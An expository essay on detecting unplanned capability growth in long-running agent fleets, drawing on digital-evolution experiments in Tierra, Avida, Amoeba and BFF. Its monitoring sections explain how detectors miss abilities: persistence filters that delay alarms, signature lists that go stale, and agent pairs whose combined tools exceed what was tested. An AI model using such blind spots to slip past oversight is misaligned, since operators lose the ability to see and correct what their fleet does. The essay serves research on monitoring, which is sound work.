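# Detecting unplanned capability growth in long-running, unsupervised agent populations

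## What unplanned capability growth is, and what it takes to detect it

Unplanned capability growth occurs when a running population of programs shows a reliable ability that it did not show before and that nobody set out to add. The programs may be digital organisms, which copy themselves inside a simulated computer, or agents, which choose and carry out their own actions, now usually with a language model. Researchers in artificial life, the study of life-like processes in software, machines and chemistry, have left populations of digital organisms to run unattended since the early 1990s. Assistants, coding agents and teams of agents now work in somewhat similar conditions, building up stored material over days or weeks. Where nobody reads this material as it accumulates, operators have to work out whether anything new has appeared, as artificial life researchers have had to do for decades.

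Suppose a company runs forty office agents that share a folder and sort email, file invoices and draft reports. Without being asked, one agent writes a short script that matches incoming payments to unpaid invoices and saves it in the folder. A month later, thirty agents run it every day. It is harder than it looks to determine whether the fleet has gained an ability.

### How populations of programs change

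Evolution can happen in any medium, including computer memory, that supports replication, variation, and competition in which some variants do better than others. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) takes these three requirements from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

A replicator is any program or pattern that causes copies of itself to be made, as a digital organism does when it copies its own instructions into a new stretch of memory. Richard Dawkins, the biologist who introduced the term, defined it more broadly as anything in the universe of which copies are made, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001). By his definition, the payment script becomes a replicator as soon as a second agent copies it. The narrower definition also requires the script to have helped cause the copying, for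 instance by being useful, so a copy made by a nightly backup of every file in the folder would not count.

In a digital organism, a mutation is typically a miscopied instruction, so the offspring might have a random instruction where the parent had an addition. If each instruction has a probability μ of changing and the program is l instructions long, an offspring matches its parent exactly with probability (1 − μ)^l. Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019) call this probability fidelity in *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*. With μ = 0.01 and l = 100, only about 37% of copies are perfect. Some errors don't affect reproduction, most of the others harm it, and occasionally one helps.

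An organism's genotype is its sequence of instructions, and its phenotype is what it does. Canino-Koning and colleagues define the phenotype as the set of logical tasks an organism performs, so two programs with different code have the same phenotype if they perform exactly the same tasks. *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction* (Dietrich and DiMarco, 2026) describes the relation in biology as many-to-many, which makes it hard to monitor a population by counting changes. What the fleet can do may stay exactly the same after a hundred files in the office folder are edited, or change after an edit to one line.

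Variants can spread through selection or drift, and an observer can easily mistake one for the other. Under selection, inherited differences cause differences in reproductive success. For example, an organism that copies itself in fewer steps leaves more offspring. Under drift, differences in reproductive success arise by chance, and inherited differences play no causal part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates drift with a blindfolded person who draws coloured balls from an urn. A large draw will roughly match the urn's proportions of colours, but a small one may not.

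The same arithmetic applies to the office fleet. If four agents each pick at random between two equally good scripts, the chance that all four pick the same one is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight, and the result looks like a unanimous preference. With twenty agents, the chance in a single round drops to about one in half a million. But if the agents keep copying one another at random and nobody adds a new script, one script will eventually displace the other. A script that starts with a tenth of the users has a one in ten chance of becoming the only one left, even though it is no better than the other. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) studies this process in populations of language models under the name memetic drift. The experiments use made-up labels and no reward, so that no label has an advantage over the others.

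Experimenters can steer selection with a fitness function, a rule that scores each variant by how well it does what they want. In Lehman and colleagues' example, a walking robot might be scored by the distance it covers before it falls. In other experiments, organisms compete for processor time or memory without such a rule, and whatever copies itself best becomes common. Almost any specific ability that evolves there is unplanned, because there is no target outcome. An ability that evolves under a fitness function can also be unplanned, because scores often reward behavior their designers didn't intend. A company that rates its agents by invoices closed and keeps the best-rated configurations is using a fitness function too.

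Open-ended evolution keeps producing new kinds of things and does not settle into a stable state. A population that evolved addition, then comparison, then further operations without end would qualify, but not one that found the shortest possible self-copier and stayed there. Taylor, Bedau and colleagues (2016) report in *Open-Ended Evolution* that researchers agree on little that is more precise than this, and some definitions also require complexity to rise. They are clear that a single new adaptation is not enough. Unplanned capability growth requires much less, and one script can be enough even if the fleet never develops another unplanned capability.

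### Why agents change when their model does not

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets, and these usually stay fixed once the model is in use. The agent around the model does not stay fixed. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, write an agent at step t as

A_t = (Θ_t, M_t, T_t, W_t)

where Θ stands for the model's weights and other model-side state, M for memory and context, T for tools and skills, and W for workflows and the routing of work among agents. In each cycle the agent observes, acts and receives feedback. An update mechanism turns the results into a set of candidate changes, a selection rule picks one of them or none, and the system commits, revises, ignores or quarantines the choice. The outcome is A_{t+1}.

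The other three terms can change even when Θ is frozen. When the office agent saves its script, T changes. Adding a note that agents should use the script for supplier payments changes M, and W changes if a coordinating agent begins to send all payment work to the script's author. For Chen and colleagues, the central case is an agent that writes, revises or inherits material that later influences what it does. They consider an agent that only looks things up in an unchanging archive a borderline case.

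Such changes can add or remove abilities. *AutoSci* (2026) describes a line of systems that become more capable by reusing memories, strategies and skills from earlier tasks while the base model stays the same. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) is about agents whose earlier skills fall out of use as new kinds of task arrive. A monitor that looks only for gains would miss these losses.

A population adds a further route, through messages and artifacts, which are lasting objects that one agent leaves and others find. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent's false output can enter a shared environment, where a second agent treats it as real and others adapt to that, until the whole system treats the output as true. Each agent reasons validly from the information it has, so checking the agents one at a time would reveal no fault.

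An office agent still differs from a digital organism, because it need not copy itself and it edits scripts on purpose, whereas mutation is random. A closer parallel may be the evolution of human technology, which Bedau discussed at the workshop that Taylor and colleagues summarise. Like inventions, scripts in a shared folder can have many parents, are changed deliberately by their makers, and reproduce only when someone or something else copies them. Descent, selection and drift still apply to them, but any result that depends on random mutation needs to be re-examined before anyone applies it to them.

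### Four changes that look alike

If a dashboard shows thirty agents matching payments this month and showed none last month, the change could have any of four explanations.

| What changed | In the office fleet | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| A new ability | No agent could match payments dependably before; now they can | Copies of the agents restored from before the change fail, even with a clear request and repeated tries |
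| A latent ability, shown for the first time | Any agent could have done the matching, had somebody asked | The restored copies succeed when asked |
| The spread of an ability already present | One agent has matched payments for months; now thirty do | Logs show the earlier use, and the number of users rises while the best performance stays level |
| A change of behaviour with no change of ability | Agents stop matching small payments after reading a note that small sums need no check | On request, they match small payments as well as ever |

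Unplanned capability growth is defined by the abilities a population shows, because at first an observer has no other evidence. A latent ability that appears and becomes reliable will therefore trigger the same alarm as a new one, and a dangerous ability is equally dangerous in either case. The operator should respond differently, though, because a latent ability points to a gap in the tests before deployment, while a new one means that the run itself produced an ability and may do so again.

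New abilities are hard to distinguish from latent ones in language models. Most current models could write a payment-matching script on request, so writing the script in the example was probably a latent ability that an odd invoice led an agent to use. But suppose that over two months the agents also fill in a table of nine hundred supplier names and the misspellings under which each supplier's payments arrive. An agent restored from the first day, with the same model and working time, could not match those payments however well anyone phrased the request. The fleet has gained a new ability without any change to the model's weights.

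A restored copy that reliably succeeds at a task proves that the ability was already there, but a failure is weaker evidence that it was absent, because a better prompt might have drawn it out. A finding that an ability is new is therefore always provisional. Latent abilities can also exist outside the weights. Chen and colleagues point out that a stored item can have no influence for a long time and then regain it when a search or a transfer brings the item back into use. Digital genomes contain something roughly similar, the switched-off remnants of instructions that once did a job, which Canino-Koning and colleagues compare to the disabled genes that biologists call pseudogenes.

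A group of agents can also have abilities that none of its members has alone. If one agent holds the matching script and another has permission to issue refunds, together they can find an overpayment and refund it. Twenty tools have 1,048,576 possible subsets, and nobody tests them all before deployment.

### The parts of a detector

Detecting unplanned capability growth in any agent population requires a record of what happened, a unit to track, a baseline of what would have happened without adaptation, a measure, and a threshold for action.

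The record has to begin before the change does and show what descended from what. For the office fleet, that means recording every save, copy and run of every file, along with the earlier file each one derives from, and keeping snapshots for restoring and testing agents. Chen and colleagues argue that detecting whether a stored influence persists and will act again later requires observation across a sequence of changes, because a one-time score cannot show it.

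The unit, or component, is whatever the record follows through time, such as a gene, a genotype, a script, an agent or a team. The choice of unit determines what the detector can find. David Ackley, another speaker at the same workshop, objected that measures with components specified in advance cannot detect when groups of units fuse into a larger one. An operator who tracks scripts will see the matching script spread but miss the pair of agents that has begun to issue refunds. Wolfgang Banzhaf argued there that novelty exists only relative to a model of the system. A faster matching script is variation within the operator's model. A script for a job nobody had listed requires a change to the model, which Banzhaf calls innovation. He reserves the word "emergence" for novelty that changes the kinds of thing a model can contain, as a new kind of collective unit might.

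The baseline shows how far scripts spread through drift, that is, by chance alone. Thirty users out of forty is evidence of a script's merit only if scripts of no particular merit do not often reach thirty users. Measuring how often they do requires observing the population, or a copy of it, when merit has no effect on which scripts spread. Artificial life researchers use a shadow run for this, a parallel run in which chance replaces selection. The equivalent is much harder to build for a fleet of agents, because an agent that picks its tools at random soon stops doing its job.

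The measure might be the number of components never seen before, how long each stays in use, or the success rate on a fixed set of tasks. Novelty alone is a poor measure. Taylor and colleagues describe bit strings (rows of zeros and ones) in an environment that favours longer strings, where new adaptive forms keep appearing forever but nothing interesting happens.

The threshold determines how much of the measured change a person should look at. One common method is a persistence filter, which the International Society for Artificial Life describes as counting an organism only if it still has living descendants a set number of generations later. The filter removes the many mutants that die out at once, but it also delays detection. The delay does not matter to a researcher studying evolution, who can wait for the end of the run, but a company that ignores every script less than thirty days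 old will learn of a harmful one thirty days late. Shortening the wait causes more false alarms, so no setting avoids both problems.

### Why artificial life is a source of evidence

Digital organisms offer conditions that no deployed fleet can match. The records are complete. *A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm for High-Throughput Phyloanalysis of Wafer-Scale Digital Evolution* (2025) notes that platforms typically log ancestry directly during a run, and Richard Lenski, who studies evolution in both bacteria and software, told O'Neill (2003), in *Digital Evolution*, that "there are no missing links in the digital world". Generations pass in seconds, and researchers can repeat a run many times with one condition changed, or replay the same run exactly to rule out measurement error. Nobody steers the organisms during a run, although the experimenter sets the rules beforehand, and in Avida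 those rules can reward organisms for particular computations.

Some biologists have doubted that such work can teach anything. In O'Neill's article, Francisco Ayala objected that computers give back only what people put in. Taken literally, this objection is too broad, since, as Lehman and colleagues point out, nobody can work out the results of many programs without running them. Paul Rainey, who works on bacteria, made a narrower and stronger objection, telling O'Neill that Avida captured little of the shifting ecological setting in which selection acts. Thomas Ray, who built the earlier system Tierra, agreed that digital evolution is an abstraction with limits on what it can predict.

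For agents, the most serious limit is the starting point. The usual ancestor in Avida can only copy itself, so when a descendant adds two numbers, that ability is indisputably new. A language model starts with a vast number of abilities that nobody has listed. Most of the work of monitoring office agents would therefore be separating new abilities from latent ones, which artificial life researchers can do with almost no effort.

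## When self-copying programs first appear in random code

The clearest case of an ability arising during a run is self-copying in a population that started with no self-copying programs. Most platforms skip this stage. Tierra and Avida both start with a hand-written ancestor, and according to *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015), Avida's designers assumed that self-replicators were too rare to find at random. The odds of finding Avida's standard ancestor seemed to support them. It is a string of 15 instructions from a set of 26, so a random string of that length matches it about once in 1.7 × 10²¹ tries. Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, calculate that a thousand processors, each testing a million strings a second, would need about 50,000 years to find it.

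That calculation covers only one string, and many others can also copy themselves. Researchers have since found replicators in random code in several systems. Their experiments are useful for detection because they distinguish when an ability first appears from when it becomes common.

The earliest related experiment dates from 1953, when Nils Aall Barricelli placed numbers on a grid of 512 cells. Groups of numbers that reproduced together appeared without any design, as Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) recount in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*. But Barricelli's rules already made each number copy itself. In the newer experiments, the rules only run programs, so copying has to come from the code.

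### A soup of random programs

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) began with a "soup" of 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, with every byte chosen at random. The programs are in BFF, an extension of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. BFF has two heads, which are pointers that each mark a position in memory. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. Four move a head one step left or right, two raise or lower the byte under the first head by one, two copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and two mark the start and end of a loop. The other values do nothing when run, though a zero can end a loop. A random program therefore contains only 2.5 instructions on average.

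In each round, or epoch, the system does the following:

1. It picks programs at random and puts them in ordered pairs.
2. It joins each pair end to end, making one string of 128 bytes.
3. It runs the string from the first byte until the code stops or has read 8,192 characters. Code and data share the same memory, so either program may change during the run.
4. It cuts the string in the middle and returns both halves to the soup as they now are.

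In most runs a few bytes also mutate at random. There is no fitness function, and no program enters or leaves the soup, so a program can become common only by writing its bytes over others. If S is a replicator and F is any program joined after it, running them produces two copies of S (S + F → 2S). One replicator that appeared in the soup is a short loop that copies a byte, moves both heads and repeats. Its heads move in opposite directions, so the copy comes out backwards, but it still works because the program reads the same in both directions.

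### Measuring takeover by compression

A replicator may be much shorter than 64 bytes and may sit at any position, and comparing all the fragments in a soup would take too much computation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues instead measured the whole soup at once with a quantity that they introduced, high-order entropy. For a string of n bytes,

high-order entropy = H − K/n

where H is the Shannon entropy, the average number of bits needed per byte by someone who knows only how often each byte value occurs. K is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the string. No method can compute K in general, so they used the size of the soup after compression with brotli, a common text compressor. The difference measures structure that lies in the order of the bytes and not in their frequencies. (Other measures of complexity come later.)

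In a string of 1,000 letters, each chosen at random from A, B, C and D, the four letters are about equally common, so H is 2 bits per letter. No description much shorter than 2,000 bits will reproduce the string, so K/n is also about 2 and the high-order entropy is about 0. In a string made of 250 copies of ADBC, the letters are also equally common and H is still 2, but "write ADBC 250 times" describes the whole string. If that description takes 50 bits, K/n is 0.05 and the high-order entropy is 1.95.

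The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many copies a soup must hold before high-order entropy rises noticeably. H starts close to 8 bits per byte. If identical copies of one program make up a fraction f of an otherwise random soup, the copies compress to almost nothing, and the high-order entropy is about 8f. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used a value of 1 to mark a transition when they compared mutation rates. Reaching that value would take about 16,000 copies, an eighth of the soup. A hundred copies would raise it by less than 0.01.

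The measure can also give false alarms and miss real changes. In a typical run, it rises during the first 1,000 epochs and then falls, without any takeover. If a single byte value filled the soup, H and K/n would both drop to zero, so their difference would not reveal the change.

Two other signals support the evidence from high-order entropy. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tagged every byte with its time and place of origin, and copied bytes keep their tags. The soup starts with about 8 million distinct tags. Without a takeover the number declines slowly to about 3 million, while in a takeover it drops suddenly, just as the high-order entropy rises. Antikythera's *Origins*, a chapter of a book by Agüera y Arcas, describes the second signal, a jump in computation. An interaction executes only a couple of instructions on average at first, but thousands after the takeover, which came at about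 15 million interactions in one run. An operator could see such a jump in a log of processor time without reading any code.

### How often replicators took over

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made 1,000 runs under each of several conditions.

| Starting soup | Length of run | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with mutation | 16,000 epochs | 40% |
| Random, no mutation, fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 epochs | about 50% |
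| Random, with mutation | 128 epochs | 0.3% |
| Random, plus one hand-written replicator | 128 epochs | 22% |

Counting takeovers misses many first appearances of self-copying programs. Even when a working replicator was present from the start, it usually failed to spread in the time allowed. Half the time, a lone replicator is the second program in its pair, and the first program's code may destroy it. Mutation can also break it.

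A replicator that survives typically fills half of a soup of n programs in about log n steps if any two programs can meet. Seventeen doublings are enough to get from one program to 131,072. A separate experiment placed 32,400 programs on a grid and let each interact only with programs up to two cells away. Takeover time then grew with the length of the grid's sides, or roughly √n, and different replicators had more opportunity to coexist. The range of interaction therefore affects how long an observer has between the first successful copies and a takeover.

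The first replicator need not be the one that takes over. In one run, the byte tags were traced to a replicator that arose at epoch 2,355 and could not tolerate zero bytes. After a period of "zero-poisoning", a new family of replicators took over the soup.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another, based on the rarity of early takeovers and the results of runs without mutation. The experiments showed that neither a lucky initial soup nor random mutation is necessary, but not how quickly replicators would appear among programs that never interact. Watching for takeovers would not reveal that rate, because a replicator cannot spread without interacting with other programs.

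### Testing programs one at a time

In July 2026 some of the same researchers revised that account in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). They tested each program by running it outside the soup. The test joins the program to 64 bytes of random noise and runs the pair. It then moves whatever is in the second half to the first half, puts fresh noise after it and runs the pair again, for a total of five runs. A program that copies itself survives because each new run starts from its latest copy. Any other program disappears after the first run, leaving mostly noise.

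The test repeats this chain in nine branches with different noise. It then counts the positions where the first half matches the original program in at least three branches, and the positions where the second halves of at least three branches agree. The smaller count is the program's score, from 0 to 64. Knierim and colleagues classify a program as a replicator if it scores at least 48. They call this threshold somewhat arbitrary, but any threshold above about 20 gives similar results. Pure noise would score far below either figure, since nine random strings would agree in this way at an average of fewer than one position across ten tests.

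The test does not require all 64 bytes to be copied because some replicators leave a few unused bytes uncopied. It uses an odd number of runs because some replicators produce a reversed copy, which then produces a copy in the original order. The original order is therefore back in the first half on the fifth run.

The test still misses programs that copy themselves to a shifted position. It also wrongly gives a high score to one program made almost entirely of two alternating bytes, which moves by two positions with each copy until its copying code wraps around and breaks. Because the test always pairs a program with noise, it would probably miss programs that can reproduce only with help from particular neighbours.

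### Random search as a baseline

Knierim and colleagues used this test to measure the average number of programs they had to examine before finding a replicator. In the soup, they tested both programs after every interaction, and for random search they tested newly generated programs that never interacted.

| Source of the programs | Programs tested per replicator |
|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5 million |
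| Random, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random, with the frequencies of bytes written in the soup shortly before takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random, each byte having an even chance of being an instruction | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction beat uniform sampling by a factor of about six, but the soup needed about 50 times as many programs as the best random search. Knierim and colleagues put this second factor at 25, which is the ratio if each interaction counts once instead of twice. Adding the value 64 helps because the two heads are then more likely to start 64 positions apart, at the same point in each program, so no code is needed to align them.

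Generating a whole new program each time changes far more bytes than an interaction does, so Knierim and colleagues also started from a random soup and mutated its programs gradually. In their main version of BFF, interactions before takeover change between one byte in 100 and one in 50. Random mutation with all byte values equally likely produced one replicator per 440 million programs at the lower rate and one per 200 million at the higher rate. With the byte frequencies measured in the soup, it produced one per 19 million and one per 10 million, still less often than interaction did. Only hand-designed frequencies produced replicators more often than interaction at both rates, and they needed fewer than a million programs per replicator when the byte value 64 was included.

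These results refute the idea that interaction in BFF is an unusually powerful way to search for replicators. They do not show that blind chance does equally well, because the winning distributions reflect a designer's knowledge of the language. Adami and LaBar had found a similar effect in Avida. Among a billion random programs of 15 instructions, they found 58 that could replicate. When they instead drew instructions at the frequencies found in those 58, a billion programs included 14,495 replicators, about 250 times as many.

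For monitoring, the size of the gain matters more than its disputed cause. Changing the raw material, without changing the rules, can make a rare ability hundreds of times easier to find. An estimate of how long an ability will take to appear is therefore no more reliable than its assumption about what the population is made of.

### Replicators that appear but do not spread

Agüera y Arcas argues in *Origins* that evolution's large steps come from mergers, in which simpler things combine into a larger one that reproduces as a unit. If replicators in BFF form this way, preventing mergers should prevent replicators from forming.

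Knierim and colleagues tested this by defining a merger as the copying of two or more consecutive bytes that no earlier step had copied together. Mergers can build on earlier mergers, so a soup's history forms a tree. A merger's depth is its level in that tree, and its width is the number of distinct parent strings behind it. The experiments capped either depth or width. If an interaction would have produced a merger above the cap, the system cancelled the interaction and returned both programs unchanged.

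Replicators still appeared, and only somewhat more slowly when the limit was as low as two. They even appeared when the limit ruled out all copying and programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one. This took far longer, with 40% of those runs producing a replicator within 50 million epochs. The limits did stop replicators from taking over, probably because a new replicator's first full copy of itself is also a merger of pieces that had not moved together before. The system cancels that interaction, but the program still scores highly on the separate test.

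Earlier work had judged these experiments by whether replicators took over the population, and concluded that limits on merging stop replicators from emerging. A population-wide measure such as high-order entropy detects when replicators spread, while testing individual programs detects when they first appear. If the population measure stays flat, the ability may be absent, it may keep appearing and dying out, or something may be holding it back. In the office fleet, counting the agents that run the payment script is like measuring high-order entropy, and asking each agent separately to match a payment is like testing each program for replication.

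Testing programs individually takes more computation than measuring compression. Nine branches of five runs make 45 runs per program, or 90 for each interaction between two programs in the soup. Someone must also decide beforehand which ability to test for, whereas measuring compression can detect copied material of any kind, including material whose function nobody has guessed.

Searching for known code takes less computation, but it works best after replicators have taken over. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) studied 524,288 programs for the Z80, a real microprocessor. They counted replicators by searching for byte sequences they had identified by inspecting earlier runs. They acknowledge that the search would miss a sequence with an idle instruction in the middle, but in all cases their counts added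 up to nearly the whole population, so the method measured dominance well. It would be poor at catching the first replicator, because some of the sequences are only two bytes long, and about 250 programs in a random soup of the same size would contain any given pair of bytes by chance.

A list of signatures can also go out of date. Replicators that used a block-copying instruction called LDIR normally took over the Z80 soup. When Cicala and colleagues disabled LDIR and its close relatives in runs where programs also had tasks to solve, replicators that used a slower instruction to copy one byte at a time took over instead. A monitor that searched only for LDIR would have missed them.

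### Earlier replicators in Amoeba and Avida

Andrew Pargellis of Bell Laboratories produced replicators from random code in the 1990s with a system called Amoeba, described in a magazine article that Harper (1996) reposted in *Re: Modelling of abiogenesis*. Amoeba started with 40 random programs and kept adding more until some could reproduce, up to a limit of 1,000 programs. About one random program in 10,000 could copy itself, and the shortest that could do so alone had five instructions. This rate is thousands of times higher than in BFF, largely because Pargellis chose a set of 16 instructions and limited program length to make replication likely.

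Amoeba kept a "gene bank" that recorded a program's genotype only if the program had produced a grandchild. In Avida, Adami and LaBar found many programs that divided into two halves, neither of which could reproduce, so they counted a program only if its offspring could also replicate. Like the five-run chain in BFF, these rules are persistence filters that check only a few generations.

In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) avoided sampling uncertainty by testing all 209 billion possible eight-instruction programs in Avida. They found 914 replicators, about one in 230 million. No seven-instruction program could replicate. The replicators formed 41 clusters, in which changing one instruction turns one replicator into another. Almost three quarters of the replicators belonged to four of these clusters.

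C G and colleagues then put ten copies of each of the 914 replicators into one population and let them compete, in 200 separate runs. At the end of each run, they traced the most common program back to its original ancestor. Three replicators were together the ancestor in 131 runs, and most never won. Those three also reproduced fastest. Which replicator appears first therefore matters little when replicators appear often, because a faster one will probably displace it. If they appear rarely, the first may have no competitor, and its design can affect what evolves afterwards.

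Amoeba also produced colonies that reproduced as a whole, which a test of individual programs could miss because a member tested alone might well fail. *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) describes a version with 32 instructions, chosen so that a random program would need nine essential ones to replicate. Colonies of typically about 200 programs arose in which each member had only seven of these. Neighbours shared instruction pointers, which mark the next instruction to run, so no member needed the code for keeping its own. Colonies were also more likely than lone replicators to arise by chance because their members needed fewer essential instructions.

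There may be warning signs before any replicator exists. Greenbaum and Pargellis (2017), in *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World*, found that the mix of instructions in a later version of Amoeba first became uneven. Short sequences then spread through memory, and some combined into replicators. They tracked these changes by measuring instruction frequencies, sequence lengths and how well one instruction predicted its neighbour. The BFF results fit this pattern, since the bytes written in the soup shortly before takeover made random search 17 times more productive than uniform sampling. But Knierim and colleagues timed that measurement by the takeover, so some of the bytes may have come from replicators that were already spreading.

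### Computing power without self-copying

A system that can carry out any computation does not necessarily support self-copying programs, as Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) prove in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*. They study cellular automata, which are grids of cells that repeatedly change state according to a fixed rule based on each cell's own state and its neighbours'. They count self-replication as non-trivial only if a bounded pattern changes over time and gives rise to any number of copies that change in the same way, which excludes cases such as dye spreading through water.

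An automaton that can run any computation may still be unable to support self-replication. In one such automaton, moving heads compute by reading and writing cells. Each head leaves a directional mark on every cell it departs from, and halts if it comes close to another head or reaches a cell that another has marked. A head can therefore compute without limit inside its own territory, but it cannot pass information to any other head and so cannot build a working copy. A stronger kind of universality, the ability to simulate every other automaton of the same dimension cell by cell, does guarantee self-replication.

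Self-copying programs may not appear even in a language that allows them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction that can express any computation. The shortest replicator they could write took 60 bytes, or 25 in a variant of the language. When they placed one of these in a soup, it often took over quickly, but random soups in both languages produced none in billions of executions. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suspect that the length of the shortest replicator matters a great deal but is not the only factor. The SUBLEQ result shows that replicators are rare under the conditions tested, but a longer run might still produce one. By contrast, the proof by Cotler and colleagues rules out replication in their automaton however long it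 runs.

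## When complex functions and new interactions evolve

The ancestor programs in Tierra and Avida could only copy themselves, so every other ability arose during the run. Most new abilities in Tierra were ways for one program to use another's code, while those in Avida were computations that earned processor time. Later work on Tierra and newer systems also found populations that kept changing without becoming more complex.

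### Parasites and cheats in Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, started each run of Tierra with a single organism of 80 instructions, which he had written to debug the system. The memory had room for 60,000 instructions, and the organisms took turns on the processor. Once they filled about 80% of the memory, a routine called the reaper began deleting them, roughly in order of age but sooner if their instructions caused errors. About one bit flipped for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and bits elsewhere in memory flipped more rarely. Tierra had no fitness function, so an organism could leave more descendants only by copying itself faster, lasting longer or making use of its neighbours.

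Two features of the design allowed organisms to interact. An organism could write only to its own memory, but it could read and run any organism's code. Instructions referred to places in memory by pattern instead of by address. To reach its copying routine, an organism searched outward for the nearest code that matched a short pattern, and sometimes the nearest match was in a neighbouring organism.

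Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. They could arise from a single flipped bit in the ancestor, which turned the pattern marking the copying routine into the pattern marking the end of the program. An organism with this mutation measured its length as 45 instructions and passed on only its first 45. Its offspring had no copying routine, but when they searched for one, they found a neighbour's and ran it. Parasites didn't harm their hosts directly, but they were strong competitors because they had less to copy. When hosts became scarce, most parasites were too far from a copying routine to reproduce, and the hosts recovered.

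Ray found several further forms, each of which depended on others already in the population.

| Form | Length of an example | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copied itself with its own routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Copied itself with a neighbour's routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Reproduced normally, while the 45-instruction parasite died out around it |
| Parasite that overcame resistance | 51 | Coexisted with the resistant host |
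| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Took over the processor of any parasite that ran its code, and used it to make copies of itself |
| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Reproduced only next to similar organisms, which passed control of execution to one another |
| Cheater | 27 | Sat between social organisms and captured control as it passed |

Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, which left a population of close relatives. An organism could then rely on similar neighbours and drop some of its own code, and the social forms became about a quarter shorter than the ancestor. Their reliance on neighbours made them vulnerable to the cheaters.

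As with the colonies in Amoeba, testing one organism at a time would have missed most of these abilities. The hyper-parasite copies itself in isolation much as the ancestor does, and it captures processors only when a parasite runs its code. Length was also a poor guide to ability. The 51-instruction parasite in the table could live with the resistant host, but fourteen others of the same length could not.

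According to Lehman and colleagues, Ray expected to spend years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing. Some of the change was plain optimization. The University of Delaware's *Messenger* reported that the smallest organism had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

Parasites also affected which other organisms survived. Ray turned off mutation and put hosts of 20 different lengths in one memory. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest lengths remained. When he added the 45-instruction parasite and ran the experiment slightly longer, 16 lengths survived, including the parasite's. He appears to have compared only one run with the parasite and one without, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

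In long runs, change came in bursts. When Ray allotted processor time in proportion to length, which removed the advantage of being short, organisms stayed close to 80 instructions long for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, depending on the run. Organisms of 400 to 800 instructions then took over within another one or two million executed instructions. The longest quiet period was about eight times the shortest, so a long period without change was little help in predicting when the next change would come.

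Growth also killed two of these populations. Ray suggested that their genomes had "melted". The mutation rate per instruction stayed the same while genomes became about ten times as long, so fewer offspring were accurate copies. At one error per 1,000 instructions copied, an organism of 80 instructions copies itself perfectly 92% of the time, but one of 1,000 instructions only 37% of the time.

### How Avida populations evolved a hard logic function

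In Tierra, an organism's opportunities came mostly from other organisms. Avida also lets experimenters reward organisms for performing chosen computations. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used these rewards in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* to study how a complex ability evolves from simpler ones.

In Lenski and colleagues' Avida experiment, organisms could earn processor time by computing any of nine logic functions on 32-bit numbers. The hardest, EQU ("equals"), outputs a 1 wherever the bits of two numbers match and a 0 wherever they differ. For the inputs 1100 and 1010, it outputs 1001. Avida's only logic instruction is NAND, which gives 0 where both inputs are 1 and 1 everywhere else. Organisms have to build every other function out of NAND operations, and EQU takes at least five. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions and could not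 copy itself.

Performing a function that needs at least n NAND operations multiplied an organism's processor time by 2ⁿ, so the two simplest functions each doubled it and EQU multiplied it by 32. An organism earned each reward only once in its life, and only if all 32 bits were correct. Because the rewards multiply, an organism that performed all nine functions received about 34 million (2²⁵) times as much processor time as one of the same length that performed none.

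Each population began with 3,600 copies of an ancestor with 50 instructions. Fifteen of the instructions did the copying, and the other 35 did nothing. No single mutation could give the ancestor even the simplest function. The runs lasted almost 16,000 generations, measured at the ancestor's replication rate.

When all nine functions were rewarded, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When only EQU was rewarded, none of 50 did, although these populations produced more genotypes on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). Lenski and colleagues also removed the reward for one or two simpler functions at a time, in all 36 possible combinations, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once under every combination and in 124 of the 360 populations overall (34%). The rate was 46% when all nine were rewarded, but the difference could be due to chance. Populations needed rewards for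 some simpler functions to evolve EQU, but not for any particular one or two.

In one population, Lenski and colleagues traced every ancestor of the organism that was most common at the end. EQU first appeared at the 111th step, counting only generations in which the offspring differed from its parent. Of the 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 18 lowered it and 48 had no effect. At step 110, a mutation knocked out NAND, one of the two simplest functions, and cut fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that genotype, but the next mutation in one of their descendants produced EQU. Reversing the harmful mutation in the first organism to perform EQU removed the ability, so the mutation had been necessary. The same was true in two of the other 22 populations that evolved EQU.

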